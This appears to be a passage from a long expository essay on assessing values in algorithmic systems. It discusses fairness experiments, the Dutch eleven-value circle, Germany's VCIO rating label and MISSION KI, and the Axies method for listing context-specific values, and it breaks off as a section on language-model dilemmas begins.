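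Biased labels may also affect fairness more than underrepresentation does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers either reduced a disadvantaged group's share of the data or changed some of its positive labels to negative. Changing the labels had a considerably larger effect on fairness. Collecting more records labelled in the same way may therefore do little to make a biased model fairer.

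One NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick and colleagues, 2019) objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. The reviewer also criticised a new training method in the paper because it needs a large set of unbiased, unlabelled data, which may be hard to find.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) partly answers the first objection with a dataset about real students. The dataset contains their exam results and judgements of them by people whom researchers had primed to be biased against male students. The researchers could therefore train models on the biased judgements and check them against the exam results. When they also used the biased judgements for the check, weaker methods of correcting bias appeared to perform better than they did. The bias came from real people, but researchers had encouraged it, and only 149 students in the data had failed the exam.

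### Limits of the experiments

Wick and colleagues could measure true accuracy in their simulated data only because they chose the share of qualified people in each group and how the labels went wrong. An employer knows neither of these things about its own data. If its managers' bias differed from the simulated bias, for example by affecting only applicants with foreign degrees, the simulation might be a poor guide to how much a correction would help.

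Experiments on real records avoid some of these assumptions, but researchers reuse the same few datasets. Adult, COMPAS and MNIST each appear in several of the studies above, and Demelius and colleagues chose all six of their datasets because similar studies had used them. The COMPAS records cover people in one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, so they can't represent criminal justice in general. Comparing people with and without glasses is a useful test of a method, but it provides little evidence about discrimination.

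The measures are also narrow. Datta and colleagues argue that mathematical definitions are imperfect proxies for human values and can give the false impression that a system respects those values. For example, a bank's system may be equally accurate for two groups, but the bank could still treat its customers unfairly by giving them no way to appeal against a refusal.

The best argument for controlled data is that only such data can isolate a cause. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov switched clipping and noise on separately while keeping the images the same, and found that the two did the most harm together. The hospital study could not separate the effects of age and group size, because its young patients were both few and easier to X-ray.

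Researchers can combine the two approaches by changing one thing at a time in real data. A hospital could remove X-rays of older patients at random until they were as rare as those of young patients, then repeat the private training. If accuracy for older patients fell sharply, that would show that the number of X-rays affects accuracy at that hospital. If it hardly changed, the difficulty of the images would be the more likely cause of the accuracy gap, and collecting more X-rays of young patients might not help.

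## Two frameworks for assessing values, and how each handles context

Computer experiments usually test two or three values at a time. An organisation that cares about eleven values has 55 pairs to consider, and few organisations could run an experiment on each. Assessment frameworks offer a shortcut by providing a list of values to check and suggestions for handling conflicts between them. A Dutch framework arranges values in a circle, and its users discuss how to balance them for each application. With a German framework, assessors grade a system once, then decide whether those grades are good enough for a particular use.

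### Eleven values in a circle

Most audits of algorithmic systems have focused on bias. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) wanted assessments to cover more than that. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, they collected values from published guidelines on AI ethics and arranged eleven of them in a circle. The circle has two axes, with a group of values at each end of each axis.

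| One end of the axis | Opposite end |
|---|---|
| **Conservation:** privacy, security, performance | **Openness:** transparency, explainability |
| **Universalism:** respect for public interest, fairness, non-discrimination | **Individual empowerment:** contestability, human control, human agency |

Conservation here means keeping information confidential and performance robust, while openness means giving people access to a system's components and reasoning. Universalism concerns equal treatment and the interests of society. Individual empowerment concerns what people can do about a decision, such as contesting it, asking a human to review it or opting out of automation.

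To make a value checkable, Yurrita and colleagues divide it into criteria. Privacy has six: consent, data protection, and people's rights to see, correct, erase and restrict the use of their data. Assessors then look for observable signs that a system meets the criteria. These signs are of three kinds:

- **Quantifiable indicators** are numbers, such as the false positive rate in each group, which is a sign of fairness.
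- **Process-oriented practices** are things the organisation does, such as obscuring personal details in the data or accepting complaints about data collection.
- **Signifiers** are documents that help people understand and use the system, such as a statement of how long the organisation keeps their data.

The framework sets no thresholds for fairness. Yurrita and colleagues note that a system can make mistakes equally often in every group and still be unfair if it makes too many. The framework shows an assessor what to look at, but the assessor has to decide what is good enough for the application.

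### The life-insurance example

To show how this works, Yurrita and colleagues imagine a team building a system that accepts or refuses applications for life insurance. It uses each applicant's physical data, employment, insurance history and medical history, including illnesses in the family. The team knows that the system should be fair and that humans should be able to intervene, but isn't sure what else to consider. It follows five steps:

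1. **Choose the values.** The circle draws the team's attention to values it might have missed, including transparency, non-discrimination and human agency. To keep the example short, Yurrita and colleagues then follow only explainability and privacy.
2. **Choose the criteria.** For explainability, people must be able to understand, trace and evaluate the decisions. For privacy, the people whose data trained the system must have agreed to this use and must keep control of their data, and nobody should be able to identify their medical details.
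3. **Choose the observable signs.** The model is a black box, meaning that people can't follow its reasoning directly, so the team needs a method that explains decisions afterwards. It also needs consent forms, descriptions of how it handles the data, and technical protection.
4. **Identify the stakeholders.** These are the developers, external auditors, experts in medicine and life insurance, and the decision subjects.
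5. **Choose how to inform each group.** The developers and auditors use software that shows what would have to be different about an applicant for the system to accept them. The medical and insurance experts and the decision subjects get simpler answers to questions such as "Why not?". On privacy, the developers and auditors read a datasheet about the data's origin and processing, while the decision subjects see icons and an interactive dashboard.

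In the fifth step, the team finds no method for discussing privacy with the medical and insurance experts. Yurrita and colleagues say this is because such experts usually examine a system for reasons that have little to do with privacy. But doctors have a duty of confidentiality, so a medical team would probably have a lot to say about who sees the records.

The example also shows a conflict between explaining decisions and protecting privacy, because some explanation methods compare an applicant with people in the training data. If the insurer told a rejected applicant that she closely resembled a past customer with a certain heart condition, she might be able to work out who that customer was. The example ends before the stakeholders decide how to handle this, and Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that giving people suitable information doesn't resolve a trade-off by itself.

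Two insurers could therefore follow all five steps and reach opposite decisions. This may be reasonable if their customers want different things. It may also happen because managers dominated the discussion at one company. The framework provides no test for telling these cases apart.

### Where the circle locates conflicts

Neighboring values in the circle should share a motive. For example, privacy and security both involve protecting sensitive information. Values at opposite ends of an axis should conflict, as privacy and explainability do in the insurance example. If these patterns held generally, a team with little time would know which conflicts to look for first.

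Some pairs fit the pattern poorly. Privacy and performance belong to the same group, and they do overlap, because Yurrita and colleagues count data efficiency as part of performance and a model that learns from fewer records is less intrusive. But performance also includes accuracy, and private training reduced accuracy on all six datasets that Demelius and colleagues tested.

Fairness and privacy are on different axes of the circle, so they are not opposite each other. They still conflict, because testing for bias often requires sensitive data, and EU law sets six conditions for using that data for this reason. An insurer that looked only for conflicts between opposite values could overlook this one.

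Fairness and contestability, by contrast, are at opposite ends of an axis. They can conflict, since an insurer that makes exceptions for people who appeal will favour applicants with the time and confidence to do so. But appeals also expose unfair decisions, and many people would call a system without appeals unfair.

Sokol and Flach's fact sheets showed that even the conflict between privacy and explainability depends on the technique. The circle is therefore more useful for raising questions than for identifying actual conflicts. The insurance team should ask what its explanation method reveals about past customers, but also check pairs of values that the circle does not mark as opposites.

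Yurrita and colleagues write that alignments and tensions between values may vary by context, and that their framework's validity and consistency are "still to be tested". They recommend testing it across scenarios, through user studies or synthetic experiments.

### How psychologists tested the original circle

The circle is modelled on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which describes ten values that guide people's lives, including tradition, conformity, stimulation and power. Tradition is close to conformity because both involve restraining oneself to meet other people's expectations, and far from stimulation because it is hard to preserve customs and seek novelty at the same time.

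Schwartz tested this arrangement with surveys, roughly as follows:

1. People rate how important various things are as guiding principles in their lives, such as social order or an exciting life.
2. Researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of ratings. It is high if people who rate one thing as important also tend to rate the other as important.
3. A computer places all the items on a flat map, so that distance shows dissimilarity. The lower the correlation between two items, the further apart they are.
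4. Researchers check whether the items that represent each value lie close together, and whether the values follow the predicted order around the circle.

The computer positioned the items using only the ratings, so the result could have contradicted the theory. Researchers repeated the test in dozens of countries and generally found a similar pattern of similarities and conflicts, even though people in different countries ranked the values differently. Neighbouring values sometimes overlapped.

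A result like this would be valuable for algorithmic systems because an assessor moving from hiring to lending would have to adjust the priorities but could keep the same circle. Researchers could look for this result by asking people how important each of the eleven values is in various applications. The table shows invented correlations for one value from each group.

| Pair of values | Position in the circle | Hiring | Lending |
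|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and explainability | Opposite | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fairness and contestability | Opposite | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Privacy and fairness | Different axes | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Explainability and contestability | Different axes | 0.3 | 0.2 |

All the correlations are positive, which can happen when some people rate everything highly, so their relative sizes are what matter. The hiring results support the circle because the opposite pairs have the lowest correlations, but the lending results contradict it. If real surveys produced both sets of results, the arrangement of the values itself would depend on context, and a single circle would mislead people in at least one of the two applications.

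The evidence for Schwartz's theory does not support the new circle, because the values differ even where they share a name. For Schwartz, security means the safety and stability of people and society, while for Yurrita and colleagues it means a system that withstands attacks. Schwartz's theory opposes universalism to power and achievement, not to individual empowerment.

The conflicts also differ in kind. Schwartz studied motives, and a person can't easily stop wanting two incompatible things. Conflicts in a computer system may result from a particular technique, and an engineer may be able to remove them by using a different one. Validating the circle therefore requires evidence on people's priorities and separate evidence on how systems behave.

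### Grades that stay the same for every use

The German framework appeared in 2020 in the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice*. The group included philosophers, computer scientists and engineers. Its leaders were VDE, an association that writes technical standards for electrical products, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. One member, the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, explains in *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence* why the group chose a rating system. The group thought that countries would never agree on ethical rules to build into algorithms, and that advisory boards inside companies could easily become a formality.

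The rating uses the VCIO model, named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. One of the group's examples runs as follows:

- **Value:** transparency
- **Criterion:** disclosure of where the data came from
- **Indicator:** "Is the data's origin documented?"
- **Observables:** a range of possible answers, from complete records of all training and operating data to no records at all

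The group stresses that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones by logic alone, so people have to negotiate at every level. In its example, people who drink from a lake want a low phosphate level, but people who fish there would accept a higher one because it is better for the fish. Both want good water quality and can agree on the phosphate reading, but they disagree about how high it should be.

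The results appear on a label like the energy labels on fridges. It grades transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability from A (best) to G. Each grade combines many indicators. The group considered averaging them but recommended minimum requirements instead, because a good result on one indicator can't make up for a bad result on another. For example, checking data for bias achieves nothing if nobody corrects the bias.

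Once a system has earned a B, its developer gains nothing by improving a single indicator to A. The group suggests adding a plus sign to the grade to reward such improvements.

The group accounts for context with a separate risk matrix, which it took from earlier work by Krafft and Zweig. One dimension is the possible harm, including the effects on fundamental rights, the number of people affected and the impact on society. The other is how much people depend on the decision, which is less if a human reviews it, if they can switch to a different system or if they can challenge the result.

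The matrix has five classes. Systems in class 0 need no label, and the group expects most systems to belong there. In classes 1 to 3, the requirements increase with the risk. For example, a regulator might demand at least a B for every value in class 2. Regulators should not allow AI in class 4, which includes autonomous weapons. The same recommendation algorithm could be in a low class when it suggests clothes and in a high one when it controls access to medicines.

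### One reoffending tool with two uses

The group gives the example of a tool that estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Parole boards could use it to decide whom to release, or support services could use it to plan help for people leaving prison. The label is the same for both uses, but the required grades may differ. The grades and requirements in the table below are invented.

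| Value | Tool's grade | Needed to plan support | Needed for parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | C | D | A |
| Accountability | B | C | B |
| Privacy | B | C | B |
| Justice | C | C | A |
| Reliability | B | C | B |
| Environmental sustainability | D | D | D |

The tool is good enough for planning support but not for parole, where it fails on transparency and justice. Stricter requirements for parole make sense because a mistake can keep someone in prison, and prisoners can't switch to another parole board. A mistake about support can also be serious, but staff can often correct it by offering help later.

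This division of labour is practical because an assessor has to grade the tool only once, and regulators can change the requirements without asking for a new assessment. A prison service could also compare the labels of competing tools before buying one.

But the grades would probably differ between the two uses. A tool that predicts reoffending reliably may be no help in deciding who would benefit from a training course. The difference is even clearer for privacy. The group itself writes that organisations may use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for, unless people agree to another use. Suppose a prisoner tells a counsellor about a drug problem to get treatment, and the tool later uses this information to advise the parole board. The second use violates contextual integrity, even though the software is the same. An assessor who graded the tool before anyone had decided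 how to use it couldn't have taken this into account.

Some of the group's transparency indicators have the same problem, because they measure whether explanations suit the people who need them. A judge, a social worker and a prisoner may each need a different explanation. A fixed grade works better for features that don't change with how the system is used, such as the completeness of the developer's records.

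It may also be impossible to reach all the required grades at once. If protecting privacy well enough for an A adds so much noise that reliability falls to a C, no version of the tool can get high grades in both. The group expects regulators to rank the values in such cases, or users to decide according to their own preferences. The risk matrix helps them judge how much is at stake, but not which value to prioritize.

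### From minimum requirements to averages

Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote a much more detailed version, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, which VDE published as VDE SPEC 90012. Universities and companies including Siemens, SAP and BASF advised them. The specification keeps the grades independent of risk and sets no minimum levels, though companies and governments can set their own. It has five values because it moves environmental sustainability into fairness.

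The specification also replaced the minimum requirements with averages. An A counts as 0 points, a B as 1 and so on up to 6 for a G. The assessor averages the points for all the indicators under a criterion, rounds the result and converts it back to a letter. The two main exceptions are that a G on a "negative anchor" indicator gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a "positive anchor" indicator gives it an A.

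The table shows how much the method affects the grade of a criterion with four indicators, three of which have an A. The second column uses the simplest minimum requirement, under which a criterion can receive a grade only if every indicator reaches that grade.

| Fourth indicator | Minimum requirement | Average | Average, if the fourth is a negative anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | B | B |
| G | G | C | G |

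Anchors prevent the worst results of averaging, but only when an indicator fails completely. They have no effect when the assessor then averages the criteria to grade the value. Privacy has three criteria, one of which covers consent and people's influence over their data. A product with a G for this criterion and an A for the other two would average 2 points, so its label would show a C for privacy. A customer could not tell from the label that the company had ignored consent.

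### A rescue robot and a face-swapping app

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argue in *Implementing AI ethics* that how assessors combine grades should itself depend on context. Hillerbrand was also in the original group. The 2025 version of the model adds a level of principles between values and criteria. Values describe desirable states, such as justice, and principles are rules for how to act, such as not discriminating. The researchers developed this version for a robot that searches for radioactive hazards, then applied it to a face-swapping photo app.

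In an invented scenario, the robot detects 95 per cent of people in a danger zone, but only 50 per cent of people of colour, so it is ten times as likely to miss a person of colour. The app produces worse pictures when the two faces have different skin tones. Both systems fail a negative anchor and so get the lowest grade for the criterion on fairness during development.

Under the 2022 rules, the assessor would average this grade with the others in both cases. Martin and colleagues consider that unacceptable for the robot, because people could die if it fails, and argue that the bad grade should apply to justice as a whole. They think averaging may be reasonable for an app that people use for fun, as long as users can see the low grade for non-discrimination.

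They also question whether only a G should count as failure. For the robot, a D for protection against attacks might already be too low. Since an operator needs to understand the robot better than a bystander does, they suggest writing separate questions for each group or using the lowest grade.

These are convincing objections to a fixed method of calculation. But the proposed solution makes labels harder to compare, because a B for the robot and a B for the app would no longer come from the same rules. It also gives more power to whoever chooses the anchors. A manufacturer choosing them for its own product could leave out the product's weakest point.

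### Starting with the use

MISSION KI, a newer German standard, begins with the application. VDE and partners including the auditing firm PwC and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS presented the voluntary standard in November 2025. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), its main purpose is to help start-ups and smaller companies show customers and investors that their systems are of good quality.

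*MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's international catalogue of tools, describes the procedure. The company first describes what its system is for, then works out how much protection each requirement calls for in that use, and finally grades the system from A to D using a version of the VCIO model. A high need for protection requires an A. Reliability always matters, but the importance of other requirements depends on the use. In software that distributes electricity, for example, non-discrimination matters little because the decisions are based on technical data, but transparency matters a lot because operators and regulators must be able to check the decisions.

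The result is valid only for the version that the company assessed, and expires if the purpose changes. If the reoffending tool were assessed for planning support, the result would therefore not be valid for parole. This solves much of the problem with fixed grades, but it requires a new assessment for every use. However, the standard is intended for systems below the EU's high-risk threshold, so it generally doesn't cover tools for hiring or credit, where a wrong decision does more harm.

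Published examples of the VCIO model mostly illustrate how it works. The AI Ethics Impact Group described its own as too incomplete for direct use, the findings about the robot and the app are fictional, and the OECD's catalogue entry lists no use cases for MISSION KI yet. But organisations have begun to adopt the model. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) advertises assessments under the new standard, and an Austrian government guide, BMKÖS's *Leitfaden Digitale Verwaltung*, includes the model in its chapter on assessing the impact of AI. Adoption suggests that people find the model practical, but it doesn't show that two assessors would give a system the same grade or that systems with better grades treat people better.

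### Objections to fixed lists of values

Both frameworks start from a list of values that experts compiled from existing guidelines, but the people affected by a particular system may care about values that are not on it. In the life-insurance example, an applicant has to report illnesses in the family, so the insurer may learn that his sister, who has not applied for anything, has a hereditary disease. The team's list of stakeholders does not mention relatives, so the people in the discussion may not think to ask for her consent.

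Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and do not claim that their values are universal. They let teams add values, as long as neighbours in the circle still share a motive and opposites still conflict. Some values do not easily meet this condition. Dignity, for instance, may require the insurer both to keep an applicant's medical details confidential and to explain why it refused her, which would place dignity at both ends of the same axis.

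Experts also disagree about which values to include. Accountability is one of the six values on the 2020 German label, but Yurrita and colleagues left it out of their circle because they consider it a matter for organisations rather than a property of systems. The environment is a separate value on the label but part of respect for public interest in the circle.

The best argument for a fixed list is that it makes an inconvenient value harder to leave out. Without the circle, the imagined insurance team might have thought of fairness and human intervention but overlooked non-discrimination in its data or the right to opt out. A list drawn up for one context, such as one produced with the Axies method, may match people's concerns more closely, but it makes applications harder to compare. A reasonable compromise is to require a team to explain why it drops any value from the standard list,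 and to ask the people affected what is missing.

### Objections to summary grades

A single letter grade can combine things that most people would consider separate. In the 2022 specification, fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. Suppose a hiring tool gets a D for the first because its developer hardly tested it for bias, but an A for the other two. The average is 1 point, so its label would show a B for fairness. A job applicant would probably think the tool treats applicants fairly, when the good grade comes largely from working conditions and sustainability. This is a problem of construct validity, and measuring each criterion more carefully would not solve it.

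Averaging also assumes that the steps between grades are equal. But going from no documentation to some may matter much more than going from good to excellent. And many of the indicators concern records and procedures, so a company could get a good grade for carefully documenting biased data.

Still, few customers would read the answers to dozens of questions, and without a summary they might ignore the assessment. A fridge's energy label is informative because it is based mainly on one quantity, electricity use, which laboratories can measure the same way for every fridge. Fairness has no such unit of measurement, so a label for algorithmic systems should state the use the assessor had in mind and show the grade for each criterion next to the overall letter.

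The two frameworks could also offset some of each other's weaknesses. Discussions based on the circle give affected people a say in the balance between values, which required grades leave little room for, but only the grades can guarantee a minimum level of protection. For example, a regulator could require every life insurer to obtain proper consent and protect its medical data, whatever the outcome of any discussion. Applicants, doctors and the insurer could then decide together how detailed the explanations should be within those limits.

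## Axies: testing a method for listing the values of one context

Axies, a method named after the Greek word for values, starts from what people have written about one subject, rather than from published guidelines as the Dutch and German frameworks do. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) defines a context-specific value as one that applies to a context and has a definition that fits it. On social media, for example, privacy might mean control over who collects and shares one's information, while physical health would probably not be on the list.

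Axies produces a list of values but doesn't rank them or measure how well a system serves them. The researchers tested it on two public debates in the Netherlands, not on algorithmic systems. The tests are still relevant to such systems because they directly compare lists made for one context with a general list.

### From opinions to a list of values

The method needs a large collection of opinions, which Liscio and colleagues took from two consultations in spring 2020. People advised the Dutch government on which Covid-19 restrictions to lift, and residents of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân advised on energy policy. Participants could explain their choices, which produced 59,461 usable texts on Covid-19 and 3,221 on energy. Software translated the texts into English because some of the annotators, the people who read the texts and note the values, were not fluent in Dutch.

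One participant wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again because "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." An Axies group would handle this text roughly as follows:

1. **Name the value.** An annotator reads the text and asks what its writer cares about. She might record "mental health", with keywords such as "loneliness" and "stress".
2. **Read something different.** Software turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For every unread text, it finds the distance to the closest text the group has seen or value the annotator has recorded. It then shows her the text with the greatest distance. If this were 0.1 for a text about lonely students and 0.7 for one about bankrupt shops, she would read about the shops next.
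3. **Stop when the list is stable.** The annotator finishes once several new texts in a row have added nothing.
4. **Merge the lists.** Three annotators combine their lists. The software shows them the most similar pair of values first, and they merge the two, reword them or keep both.
5. **Define each value.** The group writes down what someone who holds the value wants to achieve.

Six researchers who worked on values did this in two groups of three, and each group covered both subjects. For each subject, they spent a little over an hour reading and nearly two hours merging. The merging was important because individual lists varied a lot. On energy, one annotator recorded 6 values and another in the same group recorded 19. These are the final lists, in alphabetical order:

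| Subject | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being | acceptance of misbehaviour, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy | community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability | community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organisational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

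### Are the values specific to their context?

The first study had 60 participants: the six annotators, two policy experts and 52 crowd workers. An extended version added 20 crowd workers and compared the lists with the ten general values in Schwartz's theory. Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), gives the detailed results.

The policy experts, both graduate students, rated all 57 values from 1 to 5 for each subject. A high rating meant that knowing citizens' preferences about the value would help a policy maker reach a decision on that subject.

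The researchers compared two lists using Cliff's delta. It pairs each value in the first list with each value in the second, then takes the share of pairs in which the first list's value is rated higher and subtracts the share in which it is rated lower. A delta of 0 means that neither list tends to be rated higher, and 1 means that every value in the first list is rated higher than every value in the second.

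For decisions on Covid-19, the Covid-19 values led the energy values by a delta of 0.82 and Schwartz's values by 0.66. Without ties, a delta of 0.82 would mean that the Covid-19 value had the higher rating in 91 per cent of pairs. For decisions on energy, the energy values led the Covid-19 values by 0.85 and Schwartz's by 0.92. All four differences were statistically significant.

The comparison with Schwartz's values is more informative than the comparison with the other subject's list, which is easy to beat because few people would expect "landscape preservation" to help with decisions about lockdowns. The experts did not know which list a value came from, but they could often have guessed.

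A bigger problem is that only two experts rated the values. The significance tests show that the difference is unlikely to come from chance variation between values, but they don't show that other experts would agree. The researchers measured agreement using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings have little in common. After the experts discussed their largest disagreements, the correlation was 0.74 for all values but only 0.51 for Schwartz's.

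Ratings of single values also look unreliable. In the first study, the same two experts rated care and representation below 3 for their own subjects. In the extended study, they gave low ratings to control, representation, technological innovation and equal opportunities. They rated control above 3 for energy but below 3 for Covid-19, although the annotators had defined it as having and respecting rules that prevent the disease from spreading. The average difference between lists is probably real, but one low rating is not enough reason to drop a value from a list.

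### Can other people understand and use the lists?

Of the 115 crowd workers who completed the task, 72 passed enough attention checks to be included. Each worked with one list and rated, from 1 to 5, how clear its values were and how easily they could tell pairs of values apart. They also labelled texts with the values they saw in them. Three workers labelled each of the 100 texts per subject. Where a table cell has two numbers, they are for groups 1 and 2 or, in the case of Schwartz's list, for the two subjects.

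| | Covid-19 lists | Energy lists | Schwartz's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clarity | 4.47 and 4.34 | 3.95 and 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Average ease of telling pairs apart | 3.71 and 3.61 | 3.33 and 3.63 | 3.76 |
| Pairs rated below 3 | 14% | 23% | 11% |
| Labels on the 100 texts | 238 and 172 | 149 and 183 | 113 (Covid-19) and 90 (energy) |
| Values with at least "fair" agreement | 8 of 20 | 13 of 27 | 0 of 10 (Covid-19) and 2 of 10 (energy) |

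Schwartz's values, whose wording psychologists have spent years refining, were significantly clearer than the energy values (delta of 0.74) but not significantly clearer than the Covid-19 values. The least clear value was distrust, which one group had defined as the view that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf. The lists did not differ significantly in how easily pairs of values could be told apart.

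The order reversed when workers had to use the values. They applied the context-specific ones more often and agreed more about where those values belonged. Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement, corrects for chance. If workers agree on 82 per cent of decisions about a value when chance would produce 80 per cent, kappa is (0.82 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.1, which counts as poor because "fair" agreement starts at about 0.2.

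Agreement was highest for concrete values. Kappa was 0.63 for both landscape preservation and economic security, but only 0.14 for fairness on each of the two lists that include it, and close to zero for autonomy. So making a list for one context helped a good deal with subjects people can easily recognise in a text, but very little with the abstract values that matter most in assessments of algorithms. Agreement was still poor for more than half of the context-specific values.

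The test also favored Axies, because the 100 texts came from the same collections the annotators had used to make the lists. A harder test would use opinions from another consultation on the same subject.

### Do two groups produce the same list?

The researchers compared the two groups' lists by checking whether workers had applied values from each list to the same texts. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts labeled with both values divided by the number labeled with at least one. Suppose workers find "economic prosperity" in 20 texts and "economic security" in 15, and 10 of these texts have both labels. Then 25 texts have at least one label, so the similarity is 10 / 25 = 0.4.

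Every value on one group's list had a similarity above zero with at least one value on the other's. For example, "planning for rainy days" overlapped with "technical reliability" because both involve preparing for unforeseen problems. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the lists are consistent though not identical.

This standard is too weak to support much, because two unrelated values that each applied to 20 of the 100 texts would share four texts on average by chance. The researchers did not test the overlap statistically, and acknowledge that the finding needs a better experiment. The annotators were all highly educated people between 20 and 35 who lived in the Netherlands, and a group of nursing home residents might have produced a very different list.

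### What kinds of validity the tests support

The experiments provide some evidence of construct validity, because policy experts considered the values relevant and lay people mostly understood them. The evidence on reliability is mixed. External validity is largely an open question, since both topics were Dutch public policy issues from the same few months. A company that wanted a list of values for a hiring tool would first need opinions from job applicants, and the method might work less well on short complaints than on reasoned advice to a government.

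Predictive validity is untested. The experts judged that knowing citizens' priorities would help a policy maker, but no policy maker used the lists to make a decision. The researchers also did not compare Axies with the same procedure without the software, so the annotators might have produced equally good lists by reading texts at random.

### The case for general values

General values make it possible to compare contexts. If one survey asks about landscape preservation and another about mental health, nobody can tell whether people care more about security in energy policy or in a pandemic. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues partly accept this argument in *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values*, where they describe general values as suitable for questions about society and context-specific values for concrete uses.

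A general list can also include a value that nobody mentioned. Privacy is missing from all four Axies lists, although group 1 recorded "app" as a keyword for control. People advising on which restrictions to lift had little reason to bring up privacy. But when Utz and colleagues asked Germans about the drawbacks of coronavirus apps a few weeks later, privacy was a common answer. A health ministry that used the Covid-19 lists to assess a contact-tracing app would have overlooked privacy. Similarly, job applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to ask for an explanation of its decision.

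Supporters of context-specific lists can reply that a general list offers less protection than it seems to. Schwartz's ten values don't include privacy either. Comparing contexts also requires people to understand a value the same way each time, and the crowd workers rarely agreed on where Schwartz's values applied, even within one context.

An assessor could draw up a specific list and then link each of its values to a general value, but the links are uneven. In the energy texts, Schwartz's self-direction and universalism each overlapped with several Axies values, while stimulation and tradition overlapped with almost none. The specific list is the better starting point for setting priorities in a single application. A general list of values for algorithmic systems, such as the one by Yurrita and colleagues, is more useful afterwards for finding gaps in the specific list.

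### Health apps and value classifiers

A general questionnaire would be enough if people's priorities were the same in every context. In *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?*, Obie, Shahin and colleagues (2021) tested whether they are, with eight users of health apps. Each participant ranked ten general statements, such as "I really want to enjoy life", and then ten complaints based on reviews of health apps. Each set had one statement for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers then looked for groups of participants with similar rankings.

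They found three types of opinion in the general rankings and two in the health rankings. Only concern for security and for success appeared in both sets. For example, one general type's top priority was enjoyment, while one health type's was achieving a goal, such as getting data out of the app.

However, the statements differed in more than their domain. The general statement for conformity is that people should follow rules, while the health statement is a complaint about having to use a bad app to make a claim. Someone could rank the two differently without changing their mind about conformity. The survey by Bosri and colleagues had a similar problem, because the sensitive information changed along with the setting. Obie and colleagues call their study preliminary, and eight people are enough to find different types of opinion but not to estimate how common they are.

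Context also matters when an organisation has too many opinions to read and uses software to find the values in them. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) describes tests in which classifiers trained on posts from Twitter or Reddit were applied to posts from the other site. For some values, they missed most of the relevant posts. A model trained on Reddit found 21 per cent of the Twitter posts about authority, and models trained on Twitter found only 1 to 2 per cent of those on Reddit. The classifiers also became much worse at detecting fairness.

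Newer methods may transfer better. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 16 labelled datasets based on four theories of values. They found that prompting a general language model to score all related values at once worked better across several domains than classifiers trained for the task. An organisation should still check that human labellers from its own context agree with each other, then compare the model's scores with their labels.

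### Deriving values for one use of a language model

Two recent projects apply the same idea to AI systems, but ask people to use a system before they name any values. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked with 11 American students at MIT and 15 professionals from India. After some training, participants talked to a history-teaching chatbot about topics they chose, labelled the qualities they noticed in its answers, and grouped their labels. Six of the students and 12 of the professionals then met in separate groups to agree on a list.

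The students ended up with 6 qualities and the professionals with 11. Both lists include empathy, sources and a suitable level of difficulty. Only the professionals' list includes avoiding preachiness and challenging questions based on a false premise. Both groups complained of bias, but the students focused on slavery and Indigenous peoples, and the professionals on religion and colonial rule. A standard test for "bias" could therefore miss what either group meant.

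The difference between the lists is hard to attribute to nationality. The professionals had less time for discussion because of technical problems, and neither group was a representative sample. The chatbot was also instructed to teach high school students in India, so the American students were judging a tutor meant for another country. For a real history tutor, Soni and colleagues recommend recruiting people such as teachers and school students.

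In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers who used language models in their work to keep a diary of unsuitable answers. The participants then discussed in four workshops which values were at risk. The organisers deliberately gave them no list of values. One participant had asked for help with a mental health study, and the model suggested involving people who were in crisis. Others had received invented sources, or mostly American material in reply to a general question about anti-slavery movements.

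The values participants named most often, such as scientific integrity and reliability, belong to research. But some also named sustainability, care and respect, which they wanted to uphold in any context. A list based only on the norms of research would leave these out. One group pointed out that reliability and sustainability can conflict.

The participants came from the organisers' academic networks, so other researchers may have different concerns. When asked how they would like to deal with unsuitable answers from the model, participants suggested sliders for balancing values and maps showing where information came from, but some preferred to use it less or not at all. An assessment based only on which values people want a system to serve would miss that preference.

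## Language models: constructed dilemmas as tests of value priorities

The same language model may tutor a history student, help with research, draft a eulogy, check a contract and advise a teenager. Language models have too many uses for anyone to assess their values separately in each one. Researchers therefore mostly construct situations in which values conflict and look for patterns in how models respond.

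### How a dilemma becomes a ranking

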